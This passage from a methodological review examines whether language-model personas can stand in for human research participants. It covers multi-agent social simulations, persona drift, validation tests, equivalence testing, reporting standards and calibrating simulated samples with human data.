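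Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person, because the model sees all the person's earlier choices when it predicts. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate the difference with a game that has two options. For 50 rounds the first option gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds swap. People notice and switch after a few rounds. A rule that predicts the player will repeat their last choice does well, missing little more than the switch. But when the rule plays the game on its own, it tends to stay with whatever it chose first.

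Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted choices in this game better than the original Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted less after the swap, and in some runs it never switched at all. The comparison data came from a standard mathematical model of learning rather than from people. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, it made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported realistic behaviour when Centaur played alone in other tasks. But a simulated participant always plays alone, and predicting the next choice well doesn't show that a model will play like a person.

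The training also made Centaur only slightly more like people in its response to reworded moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues found that rewording changed Centaur's ratings by 1.25 points, compared with 1.18 for the Llama model it was built from and 2.20 for people.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it leads toward a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition, and note that Binz and colleagues toned down their original claim when they published the work. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) compares Centaur with theories of how people learn from rewards and concludes that its output resembles people's, but that it departs from the limits those theories place on human thinking. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator doesn't need to work like a mind. AlphaFold,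 which predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful even though it doesn't model how they fold.

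## Can groups of interacting personas show how people behave together?

The simulated participants described so far each answered alone. In a multi-agent simulation, researchers put several personas, or agents, in a shared setting and let each one respond to what the others do. They hope to learn about things that individual answers can't show, such as how a rumour spreads or why cooperation breaks down.

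Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to play 100 agents on a square map, where the distance between two agents represents how close their relationship is. Each agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone near it. Two cooperators gain 1 point each and two defectors lose 1 each, but a defector who meets a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 2. The payoffs shrink with distance. One time step runs like this:

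1. The program writes a prompt for each agent. It contains the rules, the agent's scores on the Big Five traits, its position and points, and the position and latest choice of each neighbour. It can also list the agent's last few encounters with that neighbour. This list is the agent's entire memory, because the model keeps nothing between calls.
2. The model returns a choice to cooperate or defect, a movement, and a sentence or two of explanation.
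3. The program applies all 100 decisions at once, works out the payoffs, and adds the results to the records it will use for the next prompts.

After 500 steps, or 50,000 calls to the model, the researchers measure the group outcome, such as the share of agents that cooperate and how many neighbours they have.

Simulated social networks work in much the same way. In each round of the simulations in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), some of the 100 agents become active, read a ranked feed of other agents' posts, and can write posts or follow someone. The program also prompts the agents privately for their opinions and uses the answers to measure how divided the group is.

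### Errors that feed into later turns

In a survey, a mistake about Dana affects only her own answer, but in a group simulation her answer goes into other agents' prompts, and their replies go into hers. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and neither cooperates again after a defection, which is how GPT-4 played in earlier research that Hishiki and colleagues cite. If each agent defects unprovoked in 2% of rounds, 67% of pairs (0.98²⁰) cooperate through all ten rounds. If the rate is 5%, only 36% do, so a three-point error in the individual defection rate produces a 31-point error in the share of pairs that keep cooperating.

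Small choices in how a persona is written can have effects this large. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every persona described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

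Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect. But the format also changed how GPT-5.2 played against opponents that followed a fixed rule, so some of the gap probably came from how the model first interpreted the persona rather than from the agents' reactions to each other. Presenting the history of the game differently had little effect, usually changing cooperation by less than 10 points.

Researchers have few human groups to check simulated groups against. They can check a simulated survey by asking people the same questions, but checking a society of 100 agents takes 100 people who interact under the same rules with the same information. Those 100 people provide only one group outcome, so matching 30 runs of the simulation with 30 human groups would take 3,000 people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers, found that only 36% of the simulations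 it could assess were compared with data from real human societies. Many of the others were compared with a theoretical model.

### Personas that fade

A model can also gradually stop acting like its persona during a long interaction. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured this in 28-turn conversations in which one model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and another played a friend asking about the school day. After every four turns, four models that hadn't seen the persona rated the latest messages on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms that runs from 0 to 54.

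Across GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. Reminders slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The final score was 13.2 when the full persona was repeated three times during the conversation, and 10.9 with a two-sentence reminder. In the best method, which ended at 18.9, another model wrote an instruction about whichever symptoms had changed. But that model received the ratings for each item on the scale, so its instructions partly coached the persona-playing model for the test.

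A real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation went on, and Leins and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison. But a drop of nearly three-quarters in 28 turns seems too large for that alone to explain it.

This kind of fading differs from user drift because no treatment causes it. In a group, it could look like persuasion, since agents that all slowly revert to the same polite assistant will converge in their opinions even if their arguments had no effect. Simulations that build up a long transcript are probably more prone to fading than Hishiki and colleagues' game, where each step starts from a short, fresh prompt.

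### Believable behaviour

Before he led the interview study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Generative Agents* (2023), the best-known early simulation of this kind. It placed agents with memories and plans in a small town that resembled the computer game *The Sims*. The agents talked, formed relationships and passed on news. The researchers evaluated the agents by interviewing them about their memories, plans and reactions, and having crowd workers score how believable the answers were.

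Believability is a reasonable goal for a game, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. A reader can find a conversation between two simulated neighbours convincing without knowing whether news spreads as fast in real towns as it does in the simulation. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulated societies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks of believability. Some had a language model judge whether the agents seemed human.

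Comparisons with real data can also test the wrong features of a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers who simulate social media often compare the text of simulated posts with that of real posts. If the purpose is to test a new algorithm for ranking posts, the wording matters much less than who reacts to whom, and when.

### A spiral of silence without silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. People who think their view is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation. This makes the view seem even less popular, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet too.

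Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, looked for this process in film ratings. One hundred agents took turns rating the same film from 1 to 10, based on its title, genre and a plot summary. The films were new enough that the models shouldn't have known their reputations. Some agents received a persona, such as a computer enthusiast who wants a faster machine. Some saw the "history", which was not a discussion but a single number, the average of the ratings so far. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and five small open models, and describe two of them in detail:

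| What the prompt included | Ratings by GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 8B |
|---|---|
| Persona and average rating | The majority tended to grow, and later ratings clustered together |
| Average rating only | Near-total agreement from early on, with little change |
| Persona only | Varied ratings with no consistent trend |
| Neither | Near-identical ratings, with a strong positive bias |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that a spiral of silence emerges when agents have both a persona and a history. But the prompt required a whole number from every agent, so an agent with a minority view could change its rating but could not stay silent. The simulation therefore produced conformity, whereas in Noelle-Neumann's theory people keep their opinion and hide it.

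It is also unclear whether the conformity was social. The prompt presented the number as the film's average rating, which is useful information about the film's quality for a model that otherwise has only a plot summary. People also use ratings this way, without any fear of isolation.

The majority's growth is also partly arithmetic, because Zhong and colleagues tracked its share of all the ratings so far, including the ten random ones at the start. If those ten split evenly and 70% of the next 90 are positive, the positive share rises from 50% to 68% even if no agent influences another. The persona-only condition showed no trend, which suggests that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. But the results include no comparison with human raters, so we can't tell whether people would have conformed as much, or at all.

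Other researchers do let agents stay silent. In *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents at a simulated town hall meeting on climate policy decide at each moment whether to speak. Those who reported more pressure to stay silent were less willing to speak, as the spiral of silence theory predicts. However, the program has every agent record both its perceived risk of isolation and its willingness to speak. A model trained on text about the theory could easily make the two entries fit it, much as an agreeable persona agrees with a questionnaire item about cooperation.

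### Groups compared with people

Strategic games offer the most comparisons with people because economists have run them in laboratories for decades. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collected 15 studies, mostly of older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Two of the studies had no human players, and another examined how people play against language models.

In most of the others, the models differed from people in fairly regular ways, tending to divide money more equally and cooperate more. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. But Llama 3 cooperated less than people did, and GPT-4 was worse at games where both players gain by coordinating. In a simulated market, the models' behaviour also varied less than people's. Teo worked largely from the papers' abstracts and could rarely tell how large a difference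 was.

Teo argues that people depart from the textbook solution because they can't calculate it, while models have it in their training data. This fits games in which players try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess, where models come closer to the textbook answer than people do. But it doesn't fit the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the textbook answer for a single round is to defect, and GPT-3.5 was further from that answer than people were. Companies train their assistants to be nice, which would explain this result better.

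#### Pairs that share a risk

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by giving 800 agents the same task as 764 people. Players chose one of nine places to look for food, ordered so that later places offered bigger rewards but a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each player had 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner, in which the pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Llama 3.3 70B played all the agents, with personas that were cautious, neutral or drawn to risk.

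| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did partners move toward each other? | Yes | Yes |
| Who moved more? | The bolder partner | The more cautious partner |
| Response to the gap between partners (0 = none) | −0.37 | −0.08 |
| Response to the partner's last move (0 = none) | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Credit claimed for successes minus blame accepted for failures | 0.08 | 0.03 |

People reached a compromise by responding to each other from round to round, and the agents mostly didn't, a difference that a researcher who looked only at the first row would miss. The agents' response to their partner's last move was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern of blame differed too. People who had chosen the riskier place took on more of the responsibility when the pair failed than when it succeeded, while for agents this effect was weaker after failures.

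The agents varied more when they had personas. When players chose alone, the standard deviation of their average choices was 1.36 places for people, 0.70 for agents without personas and 1.89 for agents with them. The last figure largely reflects the researchers' decision to give half of the agents the risk-seeking persona.

#### Memory and cooperation

In Hishiki and colleagues' game, the amount of memory had an enormous effect on cooperation:

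| Past encounters in the prompt | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

When agents had personality scores and remembered one encounter, groups of cooperators repeatedly formed and collapsed. Hishiki and colleagues say this resembles how people played a version of the game in an earlier experiment. But people can surely remember more than one encounter, and agents that remembered three hardly cooperated. The simulation looked human at only one of four settings, and that setting was not the most realistic, so it is weak evidence about how memory affects people.

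The personality results, which come from the setting where agents remembered one encounter, partly matched those of the human experiment. As with people, agreeable agents moved less and had more neighbours, and extraverted agents moved more. Neurotic people often switched between cooperating and defecting, but neurotic agents switched slightly less than others. Hishiki and colleagues compare only the direction of these relationships, not their size.

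Some of the agents' behavior also had nothing to do with how people behave. Defectors tended to drift to the left of the map and cooperators to the upper right, perhaps because Gemini tends to pick certain numbers when it has to give a direction.

#### Groups that reason together

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared group chats among people working on a logic puzzle with matched discussions among language models. In both, the group's answer was better than the average member's initial answer more often than it was better than the best member's. But the models followed the majority more often than people did, brought up less of the information that only one member had, and settled on an answer sooner.

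Larooij and Törnberg describe agents conforming too much in a similar way on a simulated version of Reddit, where an early like or dislike influenced later agents more than it influences people. A simulation with this bias would probably exaggerate how fast opinions converge and might underestimate how often one well-informed person changes a group's mind.

### What a group pattern can explain

A simulation can seem to support a theory about people when its agents interact roughly as the theory describes and produce the pattern it predicts, even though nobody programmed that pattern directly.

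This isn't enough because, as Larooij and Törnberg explain, a simulation of this kind can show that a set of rules is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that the rules are necessary. Other rules may produce the same pattern. In Okada and colleagues' pairs, for example, both people and agents compromised, but only the people did so by responding to each other's moves. If the human data had contained only the final choices, nobody could have told the two processes apart.

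With language models, it can even be hard to tell which rules were sufficient, because the researcher writes some of them and the model adds habits of its own. *The PIMMUR Principles* reran a study in which false news spread through a group of agents. The original prompt told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The paper also reran a study in which agents had seemed to follow the theory that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In the original version, some agents mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out from conversation who was friendly with whom, the share of groups of three that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%.

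Defenders of simulation can reply that good models don't have to be realistic. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two kinds move when too few of their neighbours are like them. No real city works this way, but the model shows that mild preferences can be enough to produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. On this view, a simulation is a thought experiment that helps researchers develop a theory, which they later test on people.

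Zhong and colleagues' film ratings have some value of this kind. They suggest that a majority can grow without any fear of isolation, so a growing majority on a real ratings website wouldn't by itself show that people are afraid to disagree. But a few lines of code that had each rater average their own taste with the ratings so far could show much the same thing. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models suit thought experiments, because a thought experiment explains something only if we can see why it comes out as it does. Nobody can follow Gemini's reasons for cooperating step by step, as anyone can with Schelling's model, and the one-sentence explanation it gives may leave out what determined the choice.

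A more modest defence is that simulations suggest hypotheses. In Bin Tareaf's simulated societies, raising the agents' openness to experience made disagreeable groups more polarised and agreeable groups less so. The pattern appeared in two model families. Researchers could test whether it also holds in human groups. If it does, it could explain why studies of single traits have reached conflicting conclusions.

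Ye and colleagues go further and argue that a result deserves more weight if it holds when the wording, design and model change, though still less weight than evidence from people. This seems right, but different models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may come from that shared source rather than from a fact about human groups.

Larooij and Törnberg do see one possible advantage over simpler models. People tell stories about their society, name its patterns and react to those names. Agents that use language could represent this, but Schelling's can't. Rumours, for example, change as people retell them. *The PIMMUR Principles* reran a study in which messages stayed fairly accurate as they passed along a chain of 15 agents. The original prompt had told the agents to be as accurate as possible, and without that instruction the messages changed faster.

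## What tests would a simulation have to pass?

Researchers who use simulated participants usually compare them with people in some way, but the comparisons differ widely in what they can show. Hullman and colleagues sorted them into types, drawing mainly on a collection of 53 studies:

| Test in use | What a pass can show |
|---|---|
| Simulated effects have the same direction and significance as human ones | The model can tell which way these effects go |
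| Simulated effect sizes correlate with human ones | The model can tell larger effects from smaller ones |
| Simulated answers are close to people's answers | The model can predict answers to questions like these |
| Raters can't tell simulated answers from human ones | The answers read as if a person wrote them |
| Simulated choices agree with a theory | The model acts as the theory says people do |
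| Experts find the results plausible | The results contain no obvious mistakes |

Expert impressions and agreement with theory are weak evidence that a simulation is valid, partly because researchers can interpret almost any result as a pass. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Brand and colleagues, who counted it in GPT's favour that simulated shoppers bought less as prices rose, as economic theory predicts. Brand and colleagues also found it promising that demand didn't always fall, because the exceptions might reveal something new about people.

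### Why a pass may not carry over

Researchers usually test whether a model matches people in some experiments so that they can use it to simulate a related experiment for which they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a close match in the original experiments doesn't guarantee a match in the new one.

Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one too, so with people we can often infer one ability from another. Language models, however, frequently pass one test of a concept and fail another that people would find easy.

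Hullman and colleagues use a statistical framework by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions for replacing people's answers with a model's. First, the model's training data must not contain the experiments that researchers want to draw conclusions about, including the test experiments. If it does contain the test experiments, the model's score will overstate how well it does on experiments it wasn't trained on. Companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models, so outsiders usually have to rely on experiments that are newer than the model.

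Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity under study. Suppose a psychologist measures how gifts in a dictator game rise with the giver's agreeableness. Let Z be agreeableness and e the model's error, meaning the simulated gift minus the real one. The simulated slope is then wrong by

Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z).

If the error in the simulated gifts rises by $3 with each standard deviation of agreeableness, the simulated slope of giving on agreeableness is $3 too steep, even if the errors average zero. Checking this requires data on real people's gifts and agreeableness, and a psychologist with enough of that data can calculate the slope without a simulation.

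Direct evidence also shows that success on one topic or measure doesn't always carry over to another. Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects that Cui and colleagues' models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had six models play the Twin-2K-500 participants. The models predicted people's answers about equally well, with accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, but reproduced from 5 to 11 of 16 psychological effects. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3-0324, reproduced 7, while the slightly less accurate DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

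A researcher can make the inference safer by listing a family of experiments in advance. For example, ten stakes, ten kinds of recipient and ten traits make 1,000 possible dictator games. If people play a random sample of these games, the model's average error on the sample is a fair estimate of its average error across all 1,000. Hullman and colleagues point to work by Manning and Horton that used this approach. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorised some of the games, but it covers only the games on the list.

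### The case for exploratory use

Anthis and colleagues, in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept that simulations have serious weaknesses but think researchers can already use them for pilot and exploratory studies. In such studies, finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives, and mistakes do less harm because a study of people follows. They consider replicating a human study with simulations more ambitious. The hardest use is running a complete study without human participants, especially one that would be impossible to run with them, such as a test of a large government policy.

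Luke Hewitt, who led the working paper on predicting experiments, takes a similar view in Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*. He would simulate a study of vaccine messages before running it, to add to his own intuition. But he doesn't think researchers can yet be confident, in most cases, that a new use is close enough to the ones they have validated.

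Even in exploratory use, a simulation has to pick out promising ideas better than chance. Hullman and colleagues warn that when true effects are rare and small, even slight bias in a model can produce many false leads. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible experiments would work in people, and that a researcher shortlists every experiment with a significant simulated effect. If the model detects 81% of the real effects and gives false alarms for 83% of the other experiments, the highest rates among Cui and colleagues' models, the shortlist would have about 83 experiments, of which 8 would work. That is about one in ten, the same rate as choosing experiments at random. Ranking the experiments by the size of the simulated effect might do better, but researchers would have to test that.

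### Testing one claim

Suppose a psychologist wants to use a simulation as evidence that more agreeable people give more in a dictator game with $100 to divide. A demanding test could have eight steps:

| Step | Failure it catches | Example of a pass | Status of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the human quantity and an acceptable error | Choosing a lenient standard afterwards | A written target of $4 more per standard deviation of agreeableness, within $2 | Setting it early is standard advice; $2 is a suggestion |
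| 2. Have ten people who don't know the outcome write the trait definitions | Definitions that describe the outcome | Readers who know about the game find no mention of giving or money | Suggestion |
| 3. Measure what each definition changes | The wrong dose, or unintended changes in other traits | Every trait is within 0.2 standard deviations of its target | Suggestion |
| 4. Fix the configuration | Adjusting settings until the result looks right | Every reported run follows a registered plan | Registering plans is established practice in human studies |
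| 5. Run negative controls | Drift in who the model portrays | Answers differ by less than 5 percentage points | Suggestion |
| 6. Add irrelevant and reversed definitions | False alarms and inattention to meaning | None of 60 irrelevant details changes gifts by $2, and reversed definitions lower them | The 5% false-alarm limit behind the 60 is a convention; $2 is a suggestion |
| 7. Compare with a new human study | Wrong effects, spread or subgroup differences | The effect passes an equivalence test, and the spread is 80% to 125% of people's | The test's 5% error rate is a convention; the margins are suggestions |
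| 8. Report every wording | Selective reporting | All ten definitions give $2 to $6 per standard deviation | Suggestion |

No field has agreed on passing thresholds for simulated participants. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) tell researchers to set thresholds before they start but deliberately don't prescribe any.

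#### The quantity and the definitions

The $4 target is an illustration based on assuming that agreeableness and giving correlate at 0.2 in people and that gifts have a standard deviation of $20. Stating the target per standard deviation of agreeableness avoids having to decide how agreeable a "very agreeable" persona is. The acceptable error has to be smaller than the $4 effect, because otherwise a simulation in which agreeableness made no difference could pass.

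The people who write the definitions might receive a textbook description of agreeableness and nothing about money or games. Some will probably still write "generous", because many people think generosity is part of being agreeable. The psychologist should therefore decide beforehand whether to remove such words, and could report the results with and without them.

To check whether the definitions produce the intended level of agreeableness, the psychologist needs measures that don't repeat their wording, such as a questionnaire with different vocabulary and ratings of text that the personas write. If the definitions are supposed to describe people one standard deviation above and below the mean, the personas should score at those levels. The target scores for other traits depend on whether the claim is about agreeable people as they are or about agreeableness alone. If agreeableness and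 conscientiousness correlate at 0.2 in people, the two groups of personas should differ in conscientiousness by 0.4 standard deviations for a claim about agreeable people, and not at all for a claim about agreeableness alone.

A questionnaire may also work differently in a simulation. Zhang and Ma compared digital twins with people on a Big Five questionnaire and found that more than half of the items differed in how strongly they were related to their trait, often with a stronger relationship in the twins. The same score may therefore indicate different levels of agreeableness in a persona and a person, which is a good reason to use more than one measure.

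#### Settings and controls

The plan in step 4 should fix the model version, prompts, temperature, number of calls and rules for discarding unusable replies. The psychologist can test prompts on other tasks first, but the accuracy of ordinary answers may not show which choices matter for the accuracy of effects. In Li and Ji's main climate experiment, the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the accuracy of the simulated answers. But the prompt, together with how its influence differed between outcomes, explained 21% to 65% of the variation in the accuracy of the effects.

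Anthis and colleagues would also like researchers to register the simulation's predictions publicly before anyone collects the human data, preferably alongside forecasts from human experts. They hadn't yet seen anyone do this.

The negative controls can be questions such as the persona's month of birth, which shouldn't vary with agreeableness. Irrelevant details, such as "You prefer window seats", test for false alarms in the outcome itself, because they shouldn't change how much a persona gives. Since thousands of calls can make almost any difference statistically significant, the psychologist should count how many details change the average gift by $2 or more. If none of 20 does, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 details, none of which changes the gift by that much.

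Li and Ji's edits to the climate messages can be adapted for trait definitions. Paraphrasing a definition should leave the effect roughly unchanged, weakening it should shrink the effect, and reversing it, such as by replacing "trusting" with "distrustful", should reverse the effect.

#### Why "no significant difference" isn't a pass

The test many researchers would use for step 7 is easier to pass when there is less evidence. They would count a simulation as accurate if the simulated and human effects don't differ significantly, but a small human study rarely finds a significant difference.

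An equivalence test assumes that the simulated effect is wrong by at least the chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. The psychologist tests whether the effect could be $2 or more too high, and then whether it could be $2 or more too low. The simulation passes only if the data rule out both possibilities at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −$2 and $2.

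Here are two invented comparisons, with effects per standard deviation of agreeableness:

| | Small human study | Large human study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 1,600 |
| Human effect | $4 | $4 |
| Simulated effect | $7 | $5 |
| 90% confidence interval for the difference | −$0.2 to $6.2 | $0.2 to $1.8 |
| Significant difference? | No (p = 0.13) | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Equivalent within $2? | No | Yes |

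(The intervals treat the simulated effect as exact, because extra calls can make its sampling error very small.)

In the small study, the simulation could be overstating the effect by as much as $6 without the difference being significant. In the large study, it is measurably wrong, but by less than the psychologist decided would matter.

Equivalence tests need large human samples. Even a perfect simulation would need a human study of about 820 people to have an 80% chance of passing. Subgroups make this harder because each one needs its own test. With 200 people in a subgroup, the confidence interval extends $2.28 on either side of the estimate, so no simulation could pass.

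By contrast, the psychologist needs only about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting the human effect itself. If the only question is whether agreeable people give more, it would be better to skip the simulation and study people directly. A test this large makes sense only if the psychologist will use the simulation for many other experiments and has a reason to think the result carries over to them, such as having tested the simulation on a random sample from a listed family of games.

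#### New data and simple competitors

The test has to use a human study that the model could not have had access to. Hewitt told Stanford University that this is getting harder, because newer models are trained on more recent studies and some can search the web. He suggests that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online.

The simulation should also do better than a simple guess. Anthis and colleagues report that in Hewitt's working paper, the correlation between predicted and real effects, adjusted for measurement error, was 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for ordinary people recruited online. Asking non-experts to guess would therefore have achieved most of GPT-4's success. Anthis and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a good simulation would be most useful for discovery.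 For the dictator game, a simple baseline would be to assume that every trait correlates with every behaviour at 0.2.

#### The range across wordings

An average can hide how much the result depends on the definition. Suppose the ten definitions produce effects from $1 to $11 per standard deviation, with an average of $5. The average is within $2 of the human figure, but a psychologist who had written only one definition could have reported anything from almost no effect to nearly three times the human one. The report should therefore show all ten results, as Cummins recommends doing for all plausible configurations.

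### Different uses need different tests

Few uses need all eight steps. To pilot a questionnaire, a researcher mainly needs to know whether simulated participants reveal its faults. The researcher can test this by planting faults, such as a rule that sends parents to the questions for people without children, and counting how many the simulation exposes. Rothschild and colleagues see much less risk in this use than in replacing human respondents. But a model doesn't get bored, so a simulated run without problems doesn't show that people will finish the questionnaire.

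To **rank messages**, a simulation has to get their order roughly right, but not the size of their effects. A charity could simulate past experiments that compared many messages and check how much better the message the simulation ranked first did in reality than the average message. A reasonable pass mark, though not an established one, would be for that message to achieve at least half of the real gap between the average message and the best one. Small differences in a simulated ranking deserve little trust. Hullman and colleagues cite simulations by Manning and colleagues that got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects.

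To **estimate an effect**, a researcher needs the full set of steps, with a margin that suits the decision. This applies even when the estimate is only used to plan a human study, because an inflated estimate leads to a study that is too small.

Passing every step still isn't enough to **test a theory**. It would show that simulated gifts rise with agreeableness about as much as real ones, but not why. If the model learned the theory from its training text, results that match the theory aren't independent support for it. A simulation can help a researcher look for situations in which two theories predict different behaviour, but deciding between them requires testing real people.

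Simulating some groups requires extra care, whatever the purpose. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, allows simulation for early exploration when participants are hard to recruit, but describes checking the results afterwards with members of the group as essential.

### What reporting standards require

Two professional standards from 2026 cover simulated participants, but neither sets a required level of accuracy.

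*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) lists 14 items that researchers should report. A panel of 80 experts voted on the final list, and each item needed more than two-thirds of the votes. The full checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, includes the exact model version, prompts, settings and number of runs. Researchers should also report whether they changed the prompts after seeing interim results, which would help readers spot a configuration tuned towards a preferred answer.

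Some of the most important questions for a simulation are optional because they didn't get enough votes. These include whether the test materials might have been in the model's training data, whether other models give the same result, and whether bias could affect the conclusions. A researcher could therefore complete all 14 required items for a simulation of a famous experiment without mentioning that the training data probably included descriptions of it.

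AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. The code now states that AI-generated responses are not research participants and that researchers shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". Researchers who use such responses must explain how they generated them and report how many human responses they collected. They must also describe how people checked the AI's output, or disclose that they don't know.

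## Can a human sample correct the errors of a simulated one?

Researchers can use human answers to correct a simulation as well as to test its accuracy. This correction is called calibration. The simulation itself doesn't need to be accurate, but researchers need human answers to every question in the study.

### How the correction works

Suppose the food bank wants to know how much the 2,200 nurses on a register would give after reading its letter. It asks 200 of them, chosen at random. A model then plays all 2,200, using personas built from the register.

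| | Average gift |
|---|---|
| The 200 nurses' own answers | $6.20 |
| The model playing the same 200 nurses | $8.30 |
| The model playing the other 2,000 | $8.10 |

The model overestimates the 200 nurses' gifts by $2.10 on average. If it makes the same average error for the other 2,000, they would give an average of $8.10 − $2.10 = $6.00.

Another way to reach $6.00 is to notice that the model portrays the 200 nurses as 20 cents more generous than the rest. Perhaps the random draw happened to pick slightly generous people, in which case the human average of $6.20 is 20 cents too high. But the model may be bad at telling who is generous, so it is usually better to apply only part of this correction:

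calibrated estimate = human mean + w × (model's mean in the large sample − model's mean for the human participants)

A weight w of 1 gives $6.00, a weight of 0.2 gives $6.16, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference when the predictions come from a machine-learning model. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that it matches survey-sampling estimators dating back to the 1970s.

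A biased model doesn't bias the estimate, because the bias appears in both of the model's averages and cancels. If the model inflated every gift by another $10, its averages would be $18.30 and $18.10, and the difference would still be 20 cents. More generally, the 200 nurses and the other 2,000 are random samples of the same population, so the model's averages for them differ only by chance. Over many repetitions, the correction averages zero and the estimate is centred on the true human mean. This is true even if the model stereotypes people or gives them all nearly the same answer.

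### What it requires

The human participants have to be a random sample of the population that the simulated participants represent, or the researcher has to weight them to match it. If the food bank asks 200 nursing students, it learns the model's error for students, which may differ from its error for experienced nurses.

The model also has to answer for both groups with the same prompt and settings, and without having seen the human answers. If a researcher fine-tunes the model on the 200 nurses' gifts, or keeps changing the prompt until the predictions fit them, the model will be more accurate for those 200 than for everyone else, and the estimated error will be too small. Researchers can avoid this by using some of the human answers to choose the prompt and the rest to estimate the error.

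Correcting a simulation with a human sample requires only that the model has had no access to these particular participants' answers. This condition is easier to meet than the one for using a simulation without correction. A researcher can calibrate a model whose training data included a journal article about the experiment, because the article affects the model's answers for both groups alike.

### How many people a simulated sample is worth

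Since the human sample alone already gives an unbiased estimate, the only reason to add the model is to make the estimate more precise. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the variance of the calibrated estimate for any weight. Let n be the number of human participants and N the number of additional simulated ones. The variance is

w² × (simulated variance) / N + (variance of human answer − w × simulated answer) / n.

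The first term is the noise in the large simulated sample, and the second is the noise in the estimated error. The weight that minimises the total is

w = (covariance of human and simulated answers) / ((1 + n/N) × simulated variance).

With that weight, the variance becomes

(human variance / n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)),

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for the same people. Without the model, the variance would be just the first factor. The size of the model's average error doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the spread of its answers, because the weight adjusts for that. If the simulated answers vary half as much as the human ones, the best weight doubles.

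Dividing n by the second factor gives the effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision without a model. For 200 people and 2,000 additional simulated participants, it is:

| Correlation | With the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 people | 95 people |
| 0.2 | 208 people | 118 people |
| 0.5 | 259 people | 182 people |
| 0.8 | 478 people | 400 people |

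(The last column assumes that human and simulated answers have the same spread.)

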